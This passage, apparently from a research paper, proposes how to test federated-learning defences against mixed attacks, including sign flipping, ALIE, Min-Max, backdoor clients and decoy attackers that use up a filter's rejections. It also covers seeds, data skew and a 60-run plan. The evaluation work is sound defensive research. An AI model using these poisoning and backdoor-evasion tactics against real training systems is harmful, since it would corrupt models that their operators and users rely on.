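The third stage corrects for chance. Suppose all 21 starting groups were equally harmful and chance moved each accuracy figure by about one point. The group with the lowest accuracy would still look about 1.9 points worse than it was. The search should include the uniform groups because a uniform attack is the worst case in a single round for the median and trimmed mean.

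Accuracy and attack success need separate searches, since the mixture that reduces accuracy most is unlikely to be the one that best preserves a backdoor. Each search can also stop too early, when no single switch makes the mixture worse but a very different mixture would be worse, so the worst mixture found may not be the worst possible.

González and colleagues already report the worst case over a set of single attacks. For each attack, they take the highest accuracy the model reached at any point in training, then report the lowest of these figures. This favours the defence, because a model that peaks early and then collapses still gets a good score. For mixtures, accuracy at a round fixed in advance is a safer measure.

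### Attackers who know the defence or each other

Researchers commonly test a defence against attackers who know how it works, though BackFed's attackers don't know the server's rule. In ByzFL, an attacker can try a range of strengths for ALIE or IPM and pick the one that moves the server's result furthest from the honest average. Li, Ju and colleagues found that SignGuard, the sign-based filter, stopped ordinary ALIE and Min-Max but became vulnerable after a small adjustment, in which the attackers reversed half of the signs while keeping the overall share of positive ones the same.

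The best attack strength for one group may depend on what the other group sends, so each group should tune its attack against the defence with the other group present. Distance from the honest average is a reasonable target for an untargeted attacker, but a backdoor client should instead maximise attack success while keeping accuracy above a set limit.

Coordinated and independent attackers need separate runs with the same clients, attack methods and numbers of attackers, so that only communication between the groups changes. Mouri and colleagues' comparison of XFED with Min-Max changed other things too. Each independent group knows only its own data and the global models it receives, while coordinated groups share what they know and choose their attack strengths together.

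One proposed test is a separate run in which the untargeted clients coordinate with the backdoor clients by acting as decoys. A test with independent attackers would miss this attack. The decoys choose the attack strength that most increases the backdoor's success, even if they do little damage themselves. If a filter rejects a fixed number of clients, obvious decoys could use up the rejections, leaving none for the backdoor clients.

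If the defence learns from examples or needs tuning, some tests must include attacks that were not used to train or tune it. With six attack methods, the team would train or tune the defence six times, leaving out a different method each time, and test each version on mixtures that include the method it left out. The meta-Stackelberg study did not run this kind of test on its mixtures.

### Wrong attacker counts and uneven data

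Many defences need an estimate of how many clients are malicious, but even a correct overall estimate can be wrong for a given round because clients are sampled at random. If 15 of 100 clients are malicious and each round samples 10, a round has 1.5 attackers on average. A defence that allows for two will face three or more in 17% of rounds. Bulyan can allow for only one attacker among ten clients, and 46% of rounds would have more.

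Dao and colleagues avoided this problem by giving Multi-Krum the exact number of malicious updates in each round. Even so, with a simple trigger, it detected 83% of these updates on CIFAR-10 and only 26% on handwritten characters. To make tests realistic, we propose routinely running the defence with half the true number, the true number and twice the true number, where its rule permits.

Researchers already commonly test several levels of non-IID data, usually setting the level with a number $\alpha$. Smaller values divide the data less evenly. Sensible levels to test are an even division, $\alpha=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.1$. Each level needs its own no-attack run because some rules fail on uneven data even without attackers.

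The test should also use the same training procedure as the real system, because a mixture that looks harmless under one procedure could be dangerous under another. Li, Ju and colleagues found that with one gradient per client per round, sign flipping had little effect on Fashion-MNIST even when 30% of clients were malicious. With 20 local training steps, it broke four of six rules when only 15% were malicious. ALIE and Min-Max, however, did more damage with single gradients.

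It is also useful to record how far apart the honest updates are. When 10% of clients sent noise on Fashion-MNIST, four of the six rules failed, and Li, Ju and colleagues traced part of the failure to the honest clients, whose gradients had become enormous. This fits the first step of the cascading errors that Jiang and colleagues describe. Logging acceptance rates in each round would help to test the remaining steps.

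### How many repetitions

Each random seed should produce a complete set of paired runs and therefore its own value of $I$. Lian and colleagues used one seed to tune their attacks and five others for the results. They point out that if all five differences have the same sign, a two-sided sign test gives $p=0.0625$. With six seeds, it gives 0.031, so the test needs at least six seeds to reach the usual 5% significance level.

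Interactions are noisier than single results because they combine four runs. If each run's result varies by about two points by chance, independently of the others, the interaction varies by about four. With six seeds, only interactions larger than about four points could then be detected. Using the same data and client sampling in all four runs should reduce the noise, but the size of the reduction can't be known in advance.

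Results also tend to vary more between runs where a defence starts to fail. In Li, Ju and colleagues' tests of ALIE on CIFAR-10, accuracy under median aggregation fell from 69% with 10% of clients malicious to 28% with 20%. The reported spread, apparently a standard deviation, rose from 0.6 to 10.7 points. In such cases a backdoor may succeed completely with one seed and fail with the next, which an average can hide. Researchers should therefore publish the result for every seed.

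### A version for a small team

A small team can start with 20 clients that all take part in every round, as in a network of institutions. Four clients flip the signs of their updates and two plant a simple backdoor, so both kinds of attacker are always present. In the uniform controls, all six attackers use the same attack.

Repeating each of the six runs with six seeds gives 36. Another 18 runs use plain averaging, six each with no attack, attack A alone and attack B alone, to check that both attacks work without a defence. In the last six, the sign-flipping clients in the mixture also scale their updates by the factor that does the most damage to this defence. The total is 60 runs, which take two and a half days at an hour each.

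| What to run or report | Status | In the minimum version |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, A alone, B alone | Established | Yes |
| Both attacks, with the interaction for each measure | Proposed here for different goals | Yes |
| Same total number of attackers, all of one kind | Established for split triggers, proposed here for different goals | Yes |
| Same data, starting model and client sampling in every run | Established | Yes |
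| Accuracy and attack success, during and after the attack | Established | Yes, for 50 rounds after the attack |
| Ruined-model rule | Proposed here | Yes |
| Acceptance rate by attacker type | Proposed here | Yes |
| Share of honest clients rejected | Established | Yes |
| Number of rounds in which both kinds took part | Proposed here | Not needed, since it is every round |
| "Together" and "apart" schedules | Proposed here | No |
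| Attack tuned to the defence | Established for single attacks | Untargeted attack only |
| Search for the worst mixture | Proposed here | No |
| Coordinated, independent and decoy versions | Proposed here | Independent only |
| Attacks left out of tuning | Proposed here for mixtures | Only if the defence learns from attacks |
| Wrong estimates of attacker numbers | Proposed here as a routine test | No |
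| Several levels of non-IID data | Established | One level, close to the real system's |
| Result for every seed | Established | Six seeds |

If the team can add only one thing, it should probably be the first stage of the search for the worst mixture. Those 21 runs would show whether the chosen pair of attacks was unusually easy to defend against.
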